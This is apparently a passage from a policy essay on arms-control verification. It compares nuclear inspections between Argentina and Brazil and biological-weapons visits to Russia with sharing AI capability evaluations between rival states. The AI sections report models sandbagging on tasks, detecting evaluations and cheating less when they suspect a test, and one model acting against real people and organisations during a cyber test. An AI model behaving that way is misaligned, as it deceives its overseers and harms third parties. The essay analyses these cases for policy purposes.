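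### An inspectorate with two owners

Carasales argues that trust built on visits is temporary, because a country also needs to be sure that its neighbour has no dangerous plans for later. In November 1990, Alfonsín and Sarney's successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material that would cover every nuclear activity in both countries. A treaty signed at Guadalajara in July 1991 established the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

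Under ABACC, Argentina and Brazil each declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors from each country then visit the other's sites and compare the records with what they find, to check that nothing is missing. They count uranium and plutonium and do not have to judge what anyone means to do with them. A government could still decide to build a bomb, but it would have to remove material that its neighbour's inspectors count, or produce more in a plant they did not know about. ABACC therefore provides some of the early warning that Brundage asks for.

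The Guadalajara treaty treats nuclear explosions more strictly than enrichment. Argentina and Brazil had both been interested in peaceful nuclear explosions and had claimed the right to carry them out. They gave up that right because, as the treaty states, a peaceful nuclear explosive could not be technically distinguished from a bomb. Enrichment has a large civilian use that inspectors can monitor, so both countries kept it and accepted inspections.

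Argentina and Brazil also had little reason to give up enrichment. Each had spent heavily to free itself from foreign suppliers, which had shown they might cut it off, and each saw mastering nuclear fuel production as proof of national standing. Giving up enrichment would also have meant accepting the inequality that had led them to reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ABACC let them reassure each other while keeping enrichment.

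Joint ownership made inspection easier to accept. Carasales thinks that neither Argentina nor Brazil would have tolerated inspectors who answered only to the other. But other countries could not know whether the joint body was inspecting properly or helping its two owners deceive them. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, which now checks the same material. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

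### Rivals but not enemies

The end of military rule is a popular explanation for this success, and Carasales gives it considerable weight. Argentina's armed forces had lost most of their prestige in the 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. The Radical Party, which came to power with Alfonsín, disliked spending money on nuclear power, and both countries' economies were in trouble. Civilian leaders therefore had good reasons to end an expensive competition.

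Democracy cannot explain how the cooperation began, however, because generals signed the 1980 agreement. Mallea and colleagues conclude that civilian rule deepened cooperation that was already under way. This mattered because the military governments had agreed to cooperate but had not opened their secret plants to each other.

The weakness of the rivalry probably mattered more. Argentina and Brazil had last fought a war in the 1820s. According to Carasales, neither ever started a nuclear weapons programme, and Mallea and colleagues found only a few isolated officials who wanted one. Both countries resented the same treaties and American restrictions. In the earlier arithmetic, this means each started out thinking the other was unlikely to be hostile, so even weak signals were enough to reassure it.

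Carasales warns against expecting the same result elsewhere. He thinks an exchange of nuclear visits would do little for two countries in conflict over almost everything else. Argentina and Brazil were also negotiating about trade, industry and economic integration, and nuclear policy was one part of a general improvement in relations.

The participants may also remember the process as smoother than it was. Both governments cite their cooperation as a success when they resist more intrusive international inspection, so their former officials have a reason to play down the difficulties. Declassified documents show more tension. A month before Alfonsín and Sarney first met in 1985, for example, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

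### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development and possession of germs and toxins as weapons. But it allows governments to keep dangerous microbes for medicine, vaccines and defence. Whether work is legal therefore depends on its purpose and the quantities involved, and the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

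The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, Vaynman and Volpe explain that the negotiators left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory. The United States, which had already decided to end its own programme, saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. But Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth having and invested heavily in them, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly did civilian research.

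In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they expanded the list of topics to declare. The forms cover high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. A truthful declaration gives other governments something to compare with their own intelligence. But nobody verifies the declarations, and in most years fewer than half of the members have submitted one. Since so many peaceful governments fail to submit declarations, a missing one is poor evidence of hostile intent.

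A completed form can also leave doubts. In 1992 Russia, which had inherited the Soviet programme, submitted a declaration with a section on past activities. American and British officials still had questions, and Russia agreed to clarify what it had written.

### Why the visits to Russia stopped

Officials from the three countries met in Moscow in September 1992 to deal with these suspicions. Russia told the others it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing site. It also said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. Outsiders could learn little from these figures without knowing how large the programmes had been.

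The three governments also agreed to visits. They began with non-military sites in Russia and set up working groups to prepare visits to military sites in all three countries. The proposed rules for military sites included unrestricted access, taking samples, interviewing staff, and recording sound and video. On paper, these rules went much further than the presidential tours in South America.

In practice, American and British experts visited only a few non-military sites in Russia. In Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, a minister counted five visited since November 1992. In Hansard (1999), a second minister counted only four, all visited in October 1993 and January 1994. The second minister may have left out a 1992 visit to an institute in St Petersburg, to which Russia had invited foreign experts as part of a separate investigation. By either count, the experts visited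 no more Russian sites between the January 1994 visits and April 1999.

The process broke down over the military laboratories. The three governments never agreed on terms for opening them, and the American and British experts did not get into the Russian sites that worried them most. Russia had some grounds for bargaining, since the agreement promised equal access and Russian officials suspected Western programmes. But a government hiding weapons would also have had reason to prolong the talks, so the Americans and British could not tell from the deadlock whether Russia was hiding weapons or bargaining in good faith.

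Other countries learned even less from the visits. The three governments could exchange information only in confidence, as another British minister explained in Hansard (1994), so the visits could not reassure anyone outside the process.

It was also harder for Russia to reassure others than it was for Argentina or Brazil, because the Soviet Union had violated the convention for years, while neither Argentina nor Brazil had broken a promise to the other. Visits to a few civilian sites could hardly remove the doubts about Russia while the military sites stayed closed.

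### How the technology affects the chances

The cases differ in technology as well as politics. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect how easily states can agree to limit it. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. The second is integration, which is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy.

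Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. It is high when military and civilian versions of a capability differ in appearance, development and deployment. It also depends on how long a state would need to convert a declared civilian capability to weapons use. A rival can count battleships from a distance because they have heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, and nobody can quickly turn one kind of ship into the other. But inspectors have to enter an enrichment plant to find out whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material.

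The more a technology is integrated into a state's industry and armed forces, the more inspections reveal about them. Inspectors who visit a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones might also learn its trade secrets, the weak points of other military drones and which buildings to bomb in a war. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn a lot about the host's nuclear industry but little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

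Combining the two properties gives four predictions:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections of a narrow activity, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons |

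To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies. Five of them changed category over time, which made 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately, five were neutral and none contradicted it.

Rockets provide some of the best evidence, because military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart while the technology's integration stayed low. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. The United States would not agree to freeze missile numbers without inspections, the Soviets refused them, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the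 two sides agreed on limits.

Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually identify what Soviet ones were for. By the 1980s, satellites served shipping companies as well as armies, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

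The overall score is less impressive than it looks because some of the predictions are loose enough to fit very different outcomes. For example, nuclear technology and early rockets belong to the same category and both count as strong support, although states agreed to nuclear inspections and failed to agree on rockets. Vaynman and Volpe could easily have improved their results by including general technologies such as electricity and semiconductors, which no arms control agreement limits. They left these out because states have had little wish to limit them.

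In earlier work on 3D printing in nuclear programmes, Volpe argued that a new technology can also make peaceful motives easier to show. Digital manufacturing leaves detailed records, which a country could share to prove that its factories were making reactor parts. If a weapons programme could not produce equally convincing records, peaceful states could expand their nuclear industries without alarming their neighbours. But the same printers might help a weapons programme hide among ordinary factories. Volpe imagines that an inspector finds a digital design for a plutonium sphere, and the company says it is for an experiment. These were predictions, and Volpe had no data to test them.

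### Testing the theory on the two histories

ABACC is a useful test of Vaynman and Volpe's prediction because it was not among the nuclear agreements they examined, and it fits the prediction well. Argentina and Brazil needed inspections because they could not tell peaceful enrichment from a weapons programme at a distance. They could accept inspections because nuclear sites revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. The inspectors also have the narrow task of accounting for nuclear material.

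Vaynman and Volpe's theory cannot explain why Brazil accepted mutual inspections in 1991 after turning them down in 1985. Enrichment was no easier to recognise as peaceful in 1991, but the political relationship had changed. Technology alone cannot explain the result either, since India and Pakistan had similar technology and built bombs. Vaynman and Volpe accept that many other things affect arms control, and claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder.

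Biological weapons fit the theory less well. It predicts that states will rarely reach agreements about technologies in the dead zone, yet more than 180 have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe call this moderate support, because the convention has no verification and the Soviet Union violated it without being easily caught. They suggest that having no treaty might even have been better.

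Their explanation also depends on a judgement about which secrets matter most. Biological and chemical weapons both have a narrow military role, but the technologies behind them have many civilian uses. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that chemical companies had fewer valuable secrets left to protect and already worked under strict regulation, while biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and fought hard against inspections. This is plausible, but no one could have predicted from the two properties alone which convention would get inspectors.

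The visits to Russia broke down over military sites. If commercial secrets had been the main obstacle, civilian sites should have been the hardest to open. Integration concerns the legitimate secrets that inspectors might see by accident, but a cheating state also has a violation to hide, and it can give the same reasons for refusing access as an honest state.

Dando and Whitby (2025) think that governments are unlikely to strengthen the biological convention quickly. When they get the chance, they will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. The declarations already exist, and the 1992 agreement showed that rivals could at least begin visits. Governments would still have to agree on how inspectors could enter military laboratories, the issue over which the American, British and Russian effort failed.

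## Can sharing test results show that a model is not a weapon?

Evaluators judge how dangerous an AI model is by giving it tasks and seeing how far it gets, because it contains nothing that inspectors could weigh like uranium. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen. Shared results can reassure a rival only if they give it evidence of what the model cannot do or what its owners plan to do with it.

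### How testers measure a dangerous ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. For a cyber test, its staff build tasks that require an attacker's skills and give the model the tools an attacker would have. They switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work, to measure what the model can do without them. They run each task several times, since a model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt.

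The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Project Glasswing, succeeded 73% of the time. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. So AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

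### Why failure proves little

An evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model takes over the test network, it has that ability, at least under the test's conditions. If it fails, the testers learn only that it failed with those tools, instructions and amount of computing time.

For example, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the attack in The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

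Results also depend on how long testers let a model work, which they measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In February 2026, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November was 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since beaten the projections. By December, a model typically used 73 million tokens to break into AISI's hardest network, so AISI would probably have recorded a failure under the February limit.

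Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest cyber rating. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of those rated Elite. A foreign defence planner would be unwise to conclude from this result that the model cannot solve Elite challenges.

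A developer can also deliberately make a model do badly on tests, and a model can hold back without being told to. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra held back on some safety research tasks without instructions.

Evaluations are therefore better at proving that a model is strong than that it is harmless. A state that wants to deter its rivals can publish a test its model passed, but to show that the model could not black out a foreign city, it can only publish tests the model failed. A hostile state could produce those failures just as easily.

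### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, such as whether it breaks rules or harms people while pursuing a goal. A government might share the results to show that its models will not attack anyone on their own initiative. But the results are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网 reported the finding to Chinese readers the next morning in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A rival therefore cannot take the model's good behaviour in the test as proof of good behaviour elsewhere, although the figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour because it suspected a test.

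Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for signs that suspecting a test affects the model's behaviour. It found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts it audited. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not say in which direction, or by how much, the choices changed.

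One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Fable 5.2, a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative.

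Testers often read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which can reveal why it behaved well. This method is becoming less reliable too. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

Testers who have the transcripts can still disagree about why a model behaved well. In one AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 used its internet access to act against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations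 disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. A rival government that sees only a summary would find it much harder to judge.

Even if tests showed that a model never attacks without orders, a rival's main worry would still be what orders the model's owners will give. No test of the model can show that, and such a model is at least as useful to a hostile government as to a peaceful one.

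### How Beijing might read one result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

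Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. The models began on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. Their goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research systems. They worked out how to do this themselves by running experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing.

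Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off an important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could have improved the models' results.

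A Chinese official reading this would learn that an American company has a model that can break into a fairly well-defended network on its own, and that a thousand attempts would cost around $170,000. The official could not conclude that any particular Chinese network would fall, because most organisations' networks differ from the test network and many have people watching them. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British technology ministry (DSIT) and cyber security agency (NCSC), warns that a high benchmark score may not carry over to real systems. But the test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, so a cautious official would prepare for something worse. The official would also learn nothing about models that American agencies might be keeping secret.

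AISI ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards off, so the results do not describe the version that the public can use. OpenAI says that with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives Beijing little reassurance, because safeguards can stop criminals from misusing the public version, but OpenAI can remove them for its own government, as it did for British testers.

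Beijing can learn much less from the result about American intentions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a company that wanted only to sell a better programming assistant would have ended up with a similar model. Beijing cannot tell from the skill whether anyone set out to build a weapon or whether anyone will use the model as one.

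The decision to publish is slightly more informative. A government planning to use these techniques would not want its targets to strengthen their defences, but British officials used the results to urge organisations to strengthen theirs. British officials have also used similar models to search the government's own code for flaws. But a hostile government might also publish to frighten its rivals, and a company might welcome the publicity. Suppose 60% of peaceful states and 50% of hostile ones would allow such a report. By the earlier arithmetic, seeing it would lower the estimated probability that a state is hostile from 30% to about 26%.

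### Ways to share a test

A state can show a rival its test results in several ways, such as publishing a report. These methods differ mainly in what the rival still has to take on trust.

| Way of sharing | What the rival learns | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Scores and test conditions | The tester's honesty and completeness |
| Exchanging methods only | How the other side tests | All of the other side's results |
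| Joint tests with the rival | Results it helped to produce | That the host supplied its real model |
| Testing the other side's public product | Its own results | That no stronger model exists in secret |
| Open weights | How the published model behaves in any test it likes | The same |
| Resident outside assessors | Reports from people with inside access | The assessors' independence |
| Secure hardware | An agreed result, without seeing the model | The hardware and the choice of model |

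Exchanging testing methods exposes the fewest secrets, which may be why the United States and China plan to start with that. Even a one-sided disclosure can help. After Mythos 5's attacks on real targets, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described new precautions, including monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access. Rivals benefit directly from such precautions, because a model that escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese hospital would look much like an American attack. But a state could adopt every safe testing practice and still be preparing for war.

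Allied states already test AI models together. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test gave models a known flaw and measured whether they could write a working exploit for it. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed leading American models. That gap could somewhat reassure Washington. But the only governments involved in the joint assessment were Western ones testing a Chinese model, and it gave Beijing no comparable information about an American one.

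American tests of Chinese models can also look like preparation for restrictions. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argues that the United States should neither ban Chinese models nor ignore their risks, but he links testing to limits on their use. A CNAS study proposed that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese editors who translated the study, whose version appeared on 虎嗅网 as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), called it a product of confrontational thinking, meant to persuade the American state to suppress China. That may be unfair, but a government is unlikely to open its models to testers if it expects the results to be used as an argument for excluding those models.

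When a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, others can test the model without asking permission. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, saying it had reduced the model's hacking ability, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Until then, nobody outside the company could check its figures, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone can now download the model (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it needs powerful computers, but American agencies have them and can run secret tests that Moonshot had no chance to prepare for.

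American lawmakers were not reassured. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. It also described their free distribution as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Releasing the models openly therefore answered some questions about what they could do but raised new suspicions about why China was giving them away. Releasing the most dangerous models to reassure others would also be reckless, because criminals could download them too.

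Assessors who work inside a company can examine models it has not released. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

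Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny makes a company's own account more complete. In the summer Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling records for METR, its staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's involvement helped correct an honest mistake, but it is less clear whether assessors would catch deliberate deception. Beijing would also see them as Americans reporting on an American company. Argentina and Brazil solved a similar problem by running their nuclear inspectorate jointly and then letting the IAEA check the same material.

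Secure hardware might let rivals test a model without trusting each other's staff. The owner would load an encrypted model onto a chip designed to keep its contents hidden, and the rival would load an encrypted set of questions. The chip would run the test and release only what both sides had agreed to share, with a digital signature to show which files it had used. The owner would not see the questions, so it could not train the model to pass the test, and the rival could not copy the model.

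No rival governments have yet announced such a test. Beijing would have to trust the chip, which an American company would probably have designed, and might fear that it had a backdoor for reading the test questions. A digital signature can show that two tests used the same model, but not that the army uses that model. Even if the test were completely secret, a poor score would set only a lower bound on the model's ability.

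### Does visible progress calm a rival?

Kreps thinks that visible progress calms rivals. She assumes only moderate openness, in which companies keep their designs and training data private but governments can follow published evaluations, the scale of training and the use of computing power. She also thinks open-weight models would help by giving everyone the same technical baseline to examine.

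Mueller and Brundage give reasons to fear that sharing test results could alarm a rival instead of reassuring it. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so an impressive published score may convince a government that it is about to lose the race. Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI could make a disarming attack on a well-run nuclear force reliable, partly because nobody could rehearse it realistically. A model's success against a simulated company network does not prove that such an attack would work, but frightened leaders may think it does.

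The earlier model of preventive war shows when each side is right. Suppose again that the rival would lose 100 if a hostile state gained a decisive advantage, and would lose 20 by attacking now. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the other state is hostile and a 30% chance that the other state will gain the advantage. Its expected loss from waiting is 15, which is less than 20, so it waits.

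Now suppose that perfect tests could reveal whether the advantage was coming. There would be a 70% chance that they showed it was not, and the rival would keep waiting. There would be a 30% chance that they showed it was, in which case the rival's expected loss would rise to 50 and it would attack. Sharing the results would therefore create a 30% chance of war where there was none before. But if the rival had initially thought the advantage was 60% likely, its expected loss would have been 30, and it would have attacked without any tests. Sharing the results would then have prevented war 40% of the time.

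Kreps's argument is therefore strongest when a rival is already close to attacking out of fear, and most open to the objection when the rival is content to wait. China seems closer to the second case. Its officials have expressed alarm about American models, but so far it has responded with warnings and calls to build its own. Her argument is stronger when the danger is an arms race, which can begin long before anyone considers war.

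Real tests also support the objection, because they can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, so their results alarm more easily than they reassure. Comparisons are a partial exception, since a government that tests foreign models alongside its own may find the gap smaller than it feared. But it could also find a gap like the one between Kimi K3 and the American models.

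Kreps accepts that a state may lose out by revealing its progress if its rival stays secretive, and that China may see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests a series of small steps that each side can check. Following Kydd's logic, governments might begin by exchanging test results for released models, and move on to unreleased models only if the first exchange went well. Released models are the safe place to start because a rival can already test many of them, but for the same reason a hostile state would give up very little by taking part.

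## What does a declared limit on AI research or use prove?

A hostile state might give up more by promising not to build, share or use something within its reach than by sharing tests of released models. Such promises can limit what a model learns, who may use it, what research its developers do, or what customers may do with it. Developers have announced limits on training, access and use, but only unnamed sources have reported the main research limit, a pause in code-breaking work.

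A declared limit reassures a rival only if it would hinder a hostile government. That depends on whom the limit binds, whether outsiders can check it and how quickly someone can undo it.

| What the limit restricts | Example | Whom it binds | What outsiders can check | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The developer, for one model | The published model's skill | Further training |
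| Access | Claude Mythos Preview | Would-be customers | Who has access, if the developer names them | A decision to admit more customers |
| Research | The reported pause in cryptography work | American companies | Almost nothing | A private instruction |
| Use | Rules on military work | Customers, by contract | The published rule, but rarely the use | A new policy or contract |

### Removing hacking from a model's training

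The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before it published the model's weights. InternetUA reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, and said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the upper limit of AI's cyber abilities.

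Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports the results of the company's own test, in which models had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering scored 90.5%, and the filtered version scored 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

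The unfiltered model therefore scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the new skill apparently came from general improvement, which fits AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of progress in programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find where it malfunctions and keep working through a long task can use those abilities to repair a program or to break into it.

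The filtering may also have been incomplete. Maier concludes from the announcement that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. A developer that filtered all the training data from the start might reduce a model's hacking ability more, but might also make it worse at programming.

The effect of the lower score depends on the attack. Suppose an attack requires ten tasks in a row, each as hard as those in the test, and success at one does not affect the next. The unfiltered model would complete the attack 37% of the time and the filtered one 12%. But if the attacker could try each task twice, the filtered model's chance would rise to 69%. This filtering would therefore hinder an impatient criminal more than an army with plenty of time and computers.

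Now that the weights are public, a rival can measure how well the filtered model hacks. The American and British institutes that tested Kimi K3 could give the filtered model the same tasks they used in the test NIST published. But they cannot confirm the drop from 90.5%, because Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version. Nor can they tell from the public weights whether a Chinese agency has a copy of the unfiltered one. A government planning cyberattacks could let a company publish the weaker model while using the stronger one itself.

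Open weights also let anyone with enough computing power train the model further on hacking material, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's warning that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot replies that open models also let more organisations check their own software. Moonshot's filtering is some evidence that the company wants to keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it is very little evidence of the Chinese state's intentions.

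### Reserving a model for defenders

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of trying to remove its cyber skills. The main argument for limiting access is that defenders who get such a model first can repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August letter that called this period the "defenders' window". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it would at first let only trusted testers use its Astra model's strongest cyber abilities.

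To an American bank, this looks like a responsible way to release a dangerous product, but a Chinese bank outside the programme sees foreigners with a tool for finding its weaknesses that it cannot use itself. Zhou Hongyi made that complaint in June, and Chinese officials privately asked why Anthropic refused them access. In September Chen Yixin, the minister for state security, publicly criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and foreign export controls. Martin reports that Chen called AI an "international public good" and wanted poorer countries to use it to catch up.

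Chen had a motive for saying so, because China promotes its open models abroad partly to spread its technology and influence technical standards. But some Americans also describe the restricted model as a national advantage. The China Books Review essay *Before parity*, published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, urges the United States to pursue "restrained advantage" while it is ahead. A Chinese official could quote it as evidence that Washington regards a private company's model as an instrument of state power.

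Restricting access to a model does little to show that a government is peaceful, because a government planning an attack would want to give access to the same people. A peaceful government would want to keep the model from criminals while defenders repaired their systems. A government planning an attack would also want its own defences repaired first, so that retaliation would do less damage, and would want to keep the model from its target.

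A peaceful government and a hostile one should behave more differently once the model has found some software flaws. The peaceful government would let companies report and repair them quickly, including those in software used mainly in China, while the hostile one would be tempted to hold some back. *Before parity* points out that China will benefit as companies patch software used around the world. Chinese engineers can count those patches, but not the flaws that nobody reported.

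The essay goes further and proposes that, in exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers use Mythos, up to a set limit, to test the software of a negotiated list of important Chinese companies. The two governments would also agree that when either country's model crossed a defined threshold of ability, defenders would get a period to catch up. China would accept the same restraint if its models moved ahead. An offer to repair a rival's software would be better evidence of peaceful intent than a promise not to attack it, because repairs would remove weaknesses that an attacker could use. Chinese companies might still refuse to show their code to American engineers, who could report some flaws and keep others secret.

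Any advantage from restricted access is likely to be short-lived. *Before parity* says Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found recent open models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 tests of narrow skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, although the gap was somewhat longer for multi-step attacks. A rival that expects to catch up within a year has less reason to fear permanent domination, whatever it thinks of who gets access.

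China has proposed a similar restriction. In October 2026, according to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report, it suggested banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malicious software, and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. China cited the danger that the tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. An export ban would not stop Chinese agencies from using the same tools at home, so Washington could raise the same objection that Beijing raises against Project Glasswing.

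### A pause in code-breaking research

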